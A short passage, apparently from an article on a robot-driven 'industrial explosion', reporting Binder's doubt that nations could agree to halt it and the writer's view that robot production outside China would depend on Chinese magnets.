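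Binder also doubts that countries could agree to stop an industrial explosion. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both stopped, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the robots, because an automated economy could arise "almost anywhere". That last claim is doubtful for the next decade, because a third country could buy chips, hire engineers and build factories, but would struggle to make tens of millions of robots a year without magnets from China.
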